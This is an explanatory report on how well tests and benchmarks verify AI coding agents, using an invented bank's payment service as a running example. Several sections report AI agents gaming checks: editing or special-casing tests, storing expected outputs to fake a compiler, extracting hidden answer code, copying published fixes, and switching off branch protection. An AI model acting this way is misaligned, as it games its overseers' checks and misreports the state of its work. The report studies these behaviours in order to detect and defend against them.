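Tests also miss things that matter to maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code. To measure this, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-generated patches as they would review real contributions (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The patches came from five models released between 2024 and 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

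The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated test score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of those patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but others worked but had problems of style or didn't follow the project's standards. The agents had only one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the size of the gap may have changed. The study is better evidence that tests don't measure everything maintainers look for than that today's agents produce unacceptable code half the time.

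The gap is wider for security. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the vulnerable code, which ranged from a single function to thousands of lines, and asked agents to write a replacement from a specification that described only what the software should do. Hidden tests checked whether the replacement worked and whether it resisted a replayed attack. Before using a task, the researchers confirmed that the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and that the fixed code passed both.

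Six recent models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and security tests on only 25.1%. GPT-5.6-Sol passed the functional tests on 89.1% and both on 24.7%, so about 72% of its solutions that passed the functional tests failed the security tests.

In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service for importing files and wrote its own test with 33 checks. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because a crafted file could make it create objects of the attacker's choosing. Across all six models, the success rate was highest for memory safety, at 34.3% of attempts, and lowest for preventing the exposure of private information, at 0.7%. Preventing exposure often depends on a policy that the specification doesn't state, such as who may see which data. A rule about whom a payment key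 belongs to is a similar policy.

Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score on both sets to 46.2%, which suggests that part of the problem is what users ask for, though more than half of its attempts still failed. Wu and colleagues chose tasks that had already led to vulnerabilities and favoured difficult ones, so these rates don't estimate how often an ordinary change is insecure. Some of the researchers also work on Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helped write the tests and was among the six evaluated.

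*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports a similar gap on SusVibes, a separate benchmark of 186 Python tasks, where one agent using GPT-5.4 scored 93.01% on functionality and 28.49% on security. For a bank, a passing functional suite is therefore weak evidence of security unless it also includes attacks.

### Porting Bun to another language

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days. The rewrite aimed to keep Bun's behaviour the same, so the existing test suite could serve as the oracle, or standard for correct behaviour. The tests were in TypeScript and could run against either version. The suite was unusually large, with 60,624 tests and almost 1.4 million individual checks on Linux.

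At first, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 did, and agents kept fixing failures until the full suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner writes that nobody skipped or deleted tests, and that he confirmed the tests were running. He also used AI reviewers and read much of the code himself, so the suite wasn't the only basis for acceptance. This is his own account, and he works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025.

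At least one failure came from a test that was too strict. It expected an error when Bun read 25,000 nested tables, because the old version ran out of space. The Rust version used less space and read them successfully. *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026), an outside analysis, reports that the developers recalibrated such tests shortly before accepting the port. It also found no direct comparison of the old and new programs beyond the existing tests. AI agents helped compile the analysis and its author has already corrected one major error, so its findings are tentative and need checking.

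By July 2026, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the port and then broke, all of which the team had fixed. Four of them show how faults can get past even a suite of this size:

- A certain kind of text file with an odd number of bytes made the new version crash.
- A leftover placeholder cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached.
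- Rust removed a necessary operation from release builds but kept it in debug builds, so a test on a debug build would have passed.
- A command that updates packages printed a stray letter after package names.

The old version also had undetected faults. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust release fixes. After accepting the port, the team also set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. About 100 billion runs of Bun's parsers led to around 15 proposed fixes. The Rust version has since shipped. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) lists 202 issues fixed in a follow-up release on 4 September, but that total covers the whole product, so it isn't a count of faults from the port.

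A bank that moved an old payment system to a new language could use its existing tests in much the same way. The retry feature is different because it adds behaviour the old tests don't cover. Passing them would show that the change hadn't broken anything they check. Someone would still have to write tests for retries, and that may well be the agent that wrote the feature.

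## Do the tests still count if the agent wrote them or could see them?

A coding agent usually writes a feature and its tests together. It runs them alongside the project's existing tests, edits the code until everything passes, and reports that the change is ready. The bank then sees a fully green result for tests that the agent partly chose and could read throughout. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe three ways in which such a result can mislead:

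- The agent optimises against the tests it can see. Its payment service handles the cases in those tests and may fail on others.
- The code and the tests share one misreading. An agent that takes "a repeated payment" to mean one repeated within the same login will tie the key to the session, and will also write tests that log in only once.
- The code is right, but its tests leave some of its behaviour unchecked. The agent ties the key to the user but never tests a second login. Nothing is wrong yet, but a later edit that ties the key to the session would pass the same tests.

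Hiding some tests keeps the agent from tailoring its code to them. Hidden tests can also expose a misreading of the specification, if their author read it correctly. But if the code is right, it passes every correct test, hidden or not, so the results don't show what the agent's own tests leave unchecked. To find that out, someone has to plant faults in the code and see whether those tests catch them, as in mutation testing.

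Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success, such as a test suite, without doing what the user intended. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats it as a special case of a false positive, meaning a wrong solution that passes the tests. Most false positives occur because the tests check too little. In reward hacking, the agent actively exploits something, such as a reference solution it has found online, but the test report looks the same in either case.

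### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests, which the agent never sees. Suppose the agent's payment service passes all 50 visible tests and 72 of 90 held-out ones. The gap is 100% minus 80%, or 20 percentage points.

The gap is of little use unless both suites test the same specification. In a small pilot, Sion and April found a gap on one task out of 20, because a hidden test required behaviour the specification did not settle. The size of the gap also doesn't show how serious the failures are. If only one of the 90 held-out tests logs in twice, the session-key fault produces a gap of about one percentage point, even though the fault breaks the bank's one firm requirement.

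The bank also loses a held-out test each time it gives a failing one back to the agent, because the agent can then see it. Sion and April would instead give the agent the input that failed, what the program did and which guarantee it broke, but not the test itself.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests combined the same features, and the specification included an instruction to expect such use. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test would do both in one query. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models.

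Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but held-out results varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and held-out scores was roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method used to choose which version of the code to develop further. More capable models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap entirely. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

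In one run, an agent asked to build a C compiler instead wrote a program that stored the expected outputs for the visible tests and looked them up. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same search had already produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but selected the fake because the fake had a higher visible score. A bank that generates several versions of a change and automatically keeps the one with the best test result could make the same mistake.

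Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked alone but not together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between the two pass rates reward hacking. That stretches the term, because the held-out tests were harder, and an honest developer who struggled with them would show a gap too. The results are much weaker evidence that agents cheat than that a visible pass rate overstates how well a program works.

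Showing the agents more demanding tests had mixed results. When the visible suite included combinations of features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points.

The gap also appeared in another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. On the *SpecBench* compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, and the standard suite contains no such programs.

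### When a test contradicts the specification

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, more directly measured agents' tendency to take shortcuts. They altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that no program could satisfy both the tests and the written specification. They instructed the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test was wrong. An agent that obeyed would fail the tests, so a pass meant that it had taken a shortcut.

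Zhong and colleagues changed one expected answer in the one-off version of each task. In the conflicting version, they added a test that required a different answer for the same input. They tested eight models from 2025. On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On 103 self-contained programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. The models' shortcuts included editing the tests, writing special cases for them, and changing how the program compares values.

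These rates may overstate dishonesty. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheatBench* that contradictory tests can lead an agent to repair a test and say so, which isn't the same as cheating. But a bank would care that an agent can break correct code to pass a wrong test, whether or not the agent is being dishonest.

The setup made a large difference:

- On the conflicting versions of the self-contained problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%.
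- On the SWE-bench tasks, an option to stop and flag the problem for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.
- Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.
- Read-only tests restored that performance and prevented edits to the tests, but not the other shortcuts.

A bank could adopt read-only tests and a way to stop at little cost.

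Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, while Zhao and colleagues found that more capable models had smaller gaps. These results are compatible because a more capable model can do more of the real work when the task is possible, and may also be better at finding a way around the tests when it isn't.

Newer models still take such shortcuts. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked 37.5% of Anthropic's impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when told not to. Longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives 45% and 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and Anthropic's problems may differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so the figures don't show a trend from the 2025 results.

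Phan and colleagues tested nine agents running on more recent models. In their software-engineering tasks, the agent had to fix a fault in a project whose history already contained the fix, and seeking out that fix counted as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol did not cheat on any of these tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on 10% and Kimi K3 on 53%, and the highest rate for any agent was 68%.

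A score of zero here applies only to this one temptation. GPT-6 Sol averaged 72% across the benchmark's ten categories, which include writing and board games. The software tasks didn't measure tampering with tests. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

Firms also can't count on spotting shortcuts afterwards. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that current measurements of shortcuts often rely on AI judges that read the agent's reasoning. Zhong and colleagues tried two Claude models as judges, which caught between 42% and 65% of the shortcuts on the SWE-bench tasks. Some of the shortcuts they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as compatibility with older software.

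### What independence means

Standards for critical software had rules about who may check whose work long before AI tools wrote any. IEEE 1012, a standard for software verification and validation, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Sion and April adapt all three to AI:

| Kind of independence | Between people | For a second AI verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The verifiers work out for themselves what the software should do. | It doesn't share the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and it may be a different model. |
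| Managerial | A separate organisation decides what to check and how. | The builder's process can't start, configure or stop it. |
| Financial | The developers don't control the verifiers' funding. | Its goal isn't tied to the builder's success. |

Asking the agent to check its own work in the same session provides none of these. A new session gives the verifier some technical independence, but less if it starts by reading the builder's tests, because it may pick up any misreading in them. For managerial independence, the bank has to run the verifier from an account that the builder can't change. This matters in practice because agents at Bashi AI had switched off branch protection around individual merges. A verifier told to "get the build to pass" has the same goal as the builder, whoever runs it.

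### A builder's tests against a fresh verifier's

Sion and April tested how much a fresh session helps, using three small Python services with ten written requirements each. They wrote the service for documents and payments themselves, a Mistral model wrote the one for room booking, and a Qwen model wrote the one for equipment loans. The services had 46 seeded faults in total. Each fault was a small edit to a correct program, caught by the hidden tests but not by the visible ones.

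Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service from the specification and the visible tests, and wrote its own tests along the way. A new session of the same model then acted as verifier. It first wrote tests from the specification without seeing the code, then read the code and added more tests, some to kill mutants that had survived. Sion and April also tried GPT-5.5 in the verifier's role. They ran each service five times and registered their two main hypotheses in advance.

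The share of seeded faults that each set of tests detected was:

| Tests written by | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| A fresh verifier, same model | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| A fresh verifier, other provider | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The same-model verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on 1 and equally well on 34. If neither had an advantage, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur about 0.6% of the time (corrected p = 0.006).

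Two of the seeded faults closely match the invented bank's problem. One was the session-key fault itself, and the other made the same mistake with the markers that keep a user's place in a long list of results. The builder had written both features correctly but never tested which user or session the keys and markers belonged to. Its tests therefore caught these faults in 0 of 10 cases (two faults, five runs each), while the same-model verifier's tests caught them in 6 of 10. The builder left this untested even though the specification said outright that payment keys belong to the user, so a clear requirement doesn't guarantee a test for it.

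The verifier caught most faults with the tests it wrote before seeing the code. Only these tests caught the fault in 27 cases, only the later tests caught it in 7, and both sets caught it in another 186. Working from the specification also led the verifier to raise questions that the builder never did, such as whether an empty payment key is valid.

This experiment supports only limited conclusions because the builder never produced a faulty program. All 15 of its programs passed every visible and hidden test, so no evaluation gap appeared in the main experiment. The results therefore offer evidence only about correct behaviour that the builder left untested, not about shortcuts or shared misreadings. Sion and April also could not measure how often the verifier would stop a bad release, because there were none. Measuring that would require harder tasks on which the builder sometimes fails.

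The verifier's advantage also came from only two of the three services. On equipment loans, the builder and the same-model verifier caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. Sion and April had revised their own payments service after an earlier pilot, which might have favoured the verifier. However, 7 of the 11 faults in the verifier's favour came from the booking service, which they didn't write.

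Extra effort may explain part of the difference. The same-model verifier used about 126,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on a typical service, in addition to those used for building. The experiment had no condition in which the builder used as many extra tokens to improve its own tests, so it can't separate the effect of a fresh session from that of extra effort.

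The same-model verifier did better than GPT-5.5 on thirteen faults and worse on none. This result is even harder to interpret, because comparing one pair of models can't separate the effect of changing provider from a difference in ability. It is a reason not to assume that a second provider helps, but it doesn't rule out that a better model from another provider would.

### Checks that fail together

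A second verifier is most useful when it catches the faults the builder's tests miss. Suppose the builder's tests miss 15% of faults and the verifier's miss 5% (these numbers are invented). If the misses are unrelated, both miss 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.75%. But if the builder's tests also miss every fault the verifier's tests miss, 5% get past both, nearly seven times as many.

Knight and Leveson studied this problem in an experiment with several versions of a program that people had developed independently. Sion and April report that the versions failed in correlated ways. People who never speak to each other can still find the same cases difficult.

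Sion and April's own results also suggest that AI tools tend to miss the same faults. With 46 faults and five runs, there were 230 chances to catch a fault. The same-model verifier missed 10, and the published rates imply that the builder's tests had also missed at least 9 of those. Both missed one loans fault in all five runs, which accounts for five of the shared misses, and the two session faults account for another four. The builder missed 34 of the 230 overall, so if the misses were unrelated, the overlap would have been one or two. These are very small numbers, and a single fault makes up half of the verifier's misses, but they are a good reason not to multiply two AI tools' miss rates together.

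Two sessions of one model share all their training, and models from different providers may have learned from much of the same text. The bank would therefore do better to have a person write the two-login test for its one firm requirement, even if it also uses a second AI verifier.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can also write tests that reject correct code. These genuine false oracles made up 0.7% of the tests from the full same-model verifier and 2.3% of those from GPT-5.5. Most of them required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that the system can't encode.

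Even a low rate of wrong tests matters if one failing test is enough to block a release. If 0.7% of tests are wrong and the errors are independent, a suite of 100 has about an even chance of containing at least one wrong test. In Sion and April's experiment, this rule would have blocked the correct program in 8 of 15 runs with the same-model verifier.

Sion and April's first count was 14 of 15 because the harness wrongly called every test function without arguments. Any test that needed arguments therefore failed on every program, including the correct one. Of the 323 tests they first counted as invalid, the harness had misreported 282. They later rescored the saved tests, and the comparison with the builder became slightly more favourable to the verifier, at 11 faults to 0.

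In one run, the builder explained why the tests were failing and left its code unchanged, which revealed the defect. That was the right response, and a bank should probably let its agents dispute tests in the same way. But an agent could also dispute a correct test to get its change accepted, so someone outside the build has to decide whether the agent or the test is right.

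## What does a benchmark score say about a coding tool, and can it be reproduced?

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a coding tool completed under stated conditions. A bank choosing a tool wants to know how often it will succeed on the bank's own code, and an auditor may want to repeat the evaluation and get the same number.

### From a bug report to a score

SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, takes its tasks from problems that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects have already fixed. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, each task pairs a GitHub report of a problem with the change that fixed it. Scoring works roughly like this:

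1. The evaluator restores the project to its state before the fix, usually in a container, which packages the code with the system files and libraries it needs.
2. The harness gives the agent the problem report and the code, but not the scoring tests.
3. The agent edits the code, and the harness saves the edits as a patch.
4. The evaluator runs two groups of tests on the patched code. One group fails on the old code and passes with the original fix, so it checks whether the patch solves the problem. The other group passes both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the patch breaks anything else.
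5. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes.

An agent that resolves 400 of 500 tasks on its first attempt has a pass@1 score of 80%. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fails one test out of sixty scores the same as an empty one.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI kept after software engineers reviewed 1,699. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder set of 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, 18 of them startups' private code bases. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, engineers built each of the benchmark's containers by hand, and people expanded the task descriptions and checked the tests.

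### What a buyer can infer

A high score shows that a tool can often navigate an unfamiliar repository and fix a problem that someone else has described. If one tool scores 30 points above another in the same harness, the bank has a good reason to try the higher-scoring one first. But it can't treat a score of 80% as the agent's success rate on payment code, which may be in another language and follow unwritten rules. METR's review by maintainers also showed that a resolved task isn't necessarily a change that a project would accept.

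Private code gives a closer comparison. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from production code that the firm licensed from companies, in areas such as billing and tax. The best of eight combinations of model and harness, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. That is far below the best public scores on SWE-bench Pro, but the tasks may be harder, and ten are too few to represent company software. The figures also come from the firm that sells the benchmark.

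The score also depends on the settings. On a benchmark from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, Claude Fable 5 scored 64.2% at its lowest effort setting and 72.9% at its highest. The average cost per task rose from $5.70 to $18.02. A bank that deploys the lowest setting has no published evidence that it will get the top score.

### Broken tasks and remembered answers

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

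In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of a specific implementation. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a code checker, imported a function called `get_annotation`. The task description didn't include that name, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, described only one of the problems its tests covered, of which there were three.

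The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. It comes to about 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or 16% of all 500. The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Some solutions evidently pass the tests for those tasks, but wrong solutions may pass too.

OpenAI also looked for contamination, meaning that a model has seen the tasks or their solutions in training. It used GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for signs that GPT-5 had revealed too much. Contamination can also hide flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning drew on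 release notes for a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but retracted this advice in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately, and this review counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The true share could be higher, because tasks that the filter missed got no closer review. OpenAI ran the audit itself and reports no independent check, so the estimate is provisional.

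The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. On some of those, a model might have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix would pass, so broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it.

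An agent can also find the answer during the evaluation. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this solution contamination and notes that it can happen even when a model never saw the task in training. In logs covering 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, NIST found only two in which o3 had read a later version of the project's code, but the models it examined were older. More recently, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

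### Benchmarks in use now

In late 2026, the coding index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* gives equal weight to three benchmarks:

- FrontierCode-AA 2.0, with 132 software-engineering tasks
- Terminal-Bench 4.1, with 66 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, with 124 technical questions about code bases

Each score is averaged over three attempts at each task. A bank that wants an agent to change code should look at the FrontierCode score separately, because answering questions about code is a different job.

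DeepSWE, another current benchmark, uses newly written tasks, a fixed harness and four attempts per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). New tasks reduce contamination at first, but they can end up in training data once they are public.

A benchmark can also change while keeping the same name. In July 2026, Scale Labs raised the number of steps an agent could take on *SWE Atlas* from 250 to 500 for newer models. It also changed the benchmark's test-writing dataset because models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had been looking up the published fixes. Scores from before and after these changes aren't comparable, so a buyer needs to know the benchmark's version and step limit as well as its name.

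### One set of runs, three results

How evaluators treat cheating can matter more than anything else in the evaluation. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

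The same runs gave these estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

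If the bank wants to know how often the agent delivers an acceptable change, it makes sense to count cheating as failure. That rule would understate what the agent could do if it had no way to cheat. The bank should choose its scoring rule before it sees the results, and keep the raw attempts so that an auditor can apply a different rule.

### Three kinds of reproducibility

An auditor who asks whether a result is reproducible could have any of three claims in mind:

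| Claim | What to pin | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The same patch gets the same verdict | Code, tests, container, dependencies, time limits and scoring rule | Flaky tests, network access, differences between machines |
| The same prompt gives the same patch | Code, container, dependencies, prompts, model version, provider, hardware, settings, harness and tools | Batch-dependent inference, silent model updates, retired models |
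| Repeated runs give the same rate | The task set, number of attempts and scoring rule, plus everything pinned for the other two claims | Too few runs, and changes to the model, the harness or the tasks |

The bank can control the verdict almost completely. The main obstacle is flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with the same code. Suppose a task has 50 tests, and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs. A correct patch then fails the task about 5% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The bank can find flaky tests by running them many times on the known correct fix. It should investigate an occasional failure before dismissing it as noise, because in the payment service the cause might be a rare case of two servers debiting the same account at once.

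Evaluators who save a tool's patches can check the verdicts by grading the patches again. In a benchmark of program proofs, Zhai and colleagues regraded one model's saved answers using one grading process instead of four, and no verdict changed.

Getting the same patch from the same prompt is much harder. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks among them. Temperature zero removes this randomness by making the model pick the most probable token. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, warns that outputs still vary at this setting, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

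Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a different result. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 differs slightly from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference this small can change which one the model selects. The agent might then open a different file first and produce a different patch.

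Providers can also change the model or how they run it without telling the customer. NAAIMES lists quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, as one way a provider may serve a degraded version. Once a provider retires a hosted model, nobody outside the company can run it again. A bank that runs an openly available model on its own machines avoids most of these problems, though it still has to control batching.

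To decide whether to release the agent's patch, the bank can save it, then test and review that exact version, so the agent doesn't need to produce the same patch twice. Regenerating it would mainly help someone investigating why the agent wrote it.

The bank needs a stable success rate to evaluate the tool. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. Pass@1 for the same configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero. A vendor's claimed improvement of 2 points could therefore be chance if the vendor ran each version only once.

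Averaging scores over repeated runs reduces random error, but slowly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) calculated that an evaluator needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs.

An average score can also stay steady while results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one evaluation five times, and its overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. This matters to a bank because it can keep the tasks an agent fails for people to do only if those tasks are the same in every run.

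Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent solves a task 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@5 is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, while pass^5 is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Pass@5 is useful only if a bank can reliably identify a successful attempt. A bank that plans to use each patch without choosing among several attempts should look at pass@1 and pass^5.

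### An evaluation package for a regulated buyer

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results, for agents as well as models. NAAIMES still cited the draft in July, in guidance that builds on it. That guidance formally excludes evaluations of agents, but NAAIMES says many of its practices apply to them.

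Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft treats repeated runs too much as a question of cost. The researchers run each task five times and want evaluators to report how results vary by task and how severe the failures are. In a customer-service benchmark they examined, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common failures for every model. Such an error matters far more to a bank than a badly formatted reply, but an accuracy score counts them equally.

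The invented bank could build its package from 40 past changes to its payment systems. For each one, it would restore the old code, remove the later history so that the agent can't find the fix, and write tests from the requirement. Engineers should confirm that the tests accept more than one correct solution. One task would be the retry feature, with a test that logs in twice. The bank must keep these tasks private, so it also has to check whether the model's provider keeps the prompts or trains on them.

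The bank should adjust its prompts and settings on separate tasks, because tuning on the final 40 would inflate the score. It should then freeze the configuration and run each of the 40 tasks five times. Suppose the agent succeeds in 140 of the 200 attempts, or 70%. Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent, so the margin of error can be wider than 200 attempts would suggest. If the agent always passed 28 tasks and always failed 12, the 95% margin for similar tasks in general would be about 14 points either way, compared with about 6 if all 200 results were independent. More runs of the same tasks wouldn't narrow that margin, though more tasks would. NIST's report AI 800-3 describes statistical methods that can separate variation between tasks from variation between runs.

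Small comparisons can mislead. On 31 programs, Zhai and colleagues found that extra guidance raised one model's accepted proofs from 15 to 19, a gain of 12.9 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from a loss of 9.7 points to a gain of 35.5, and a second model did slightly worse with the same guidance. The researchers counted every original attempt, including those that ran out of time or money. The bank should do the same, because dropping failed attempts as technical problems would raise the agent's score.

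The package should contain:

- the tasks, tests and known correct fixes, with their versions
- the container images and a list of exact dependencies
- the model identifier, provider, dates, settings, prompts, tools and harness version
- every patch, verdict and full transcript, including failures and suspected cheating
- the success rate with its interval, results for each task, and the severity of each failure
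- the scoring rule and the results that would block the agent's use, both fixed in advance

Whether the results block use of the agent shouldn't depend on its average score alone. One double charge on the retry task could rule out unsupervised use in payments even if the agent scored 95% overall. But five clean attempts at that task would provide little evidence about rare failures. The bank can sign the finished package so an auditor can detect later changes.

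The bank also needs a rule for when the result expires. A new model, provider, harness or effort setting should trigger the full evaluation before the bank relies on the agent again, and a qualified tool may also need requalification. Because a provider can change a model without notice, the bank should also rerun the tasks on a schedule. Using the same tasks removes the uncertainty from task choice, but random variation remains. If the agent solves each of the 40 tasks about 70% of the time, two sets of 200 attempts could differ by up to 9 points through chance alone. A monthly check of this size would therefore catch a large decline but could easily miss a drop of 3 points.

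If the provider retires the model, the bank can still regrade the saved patches and examine the transcripts, but it can't collect new attempts. The old success rate still describes the retired model, but the replacement needs its own evaluation.

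## How low a failure rate can failure-free runs support?

Suppose the invented bank's agent makes 300 changes and none turns out to be bad. An agent that gets one change in 500 wrong would have a better than even chance of the same record. The 300 good changes can therefore put an upper limit on how often the agent fails, but they can't show that it never does.

### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the chance that a single run fails. If *p* stays the same and the runs are independent, so that one result doesn't change the odds for the next, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

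*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were higher than the bound, the bank would see a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability would also depend on how plausible each rate was before the runs.

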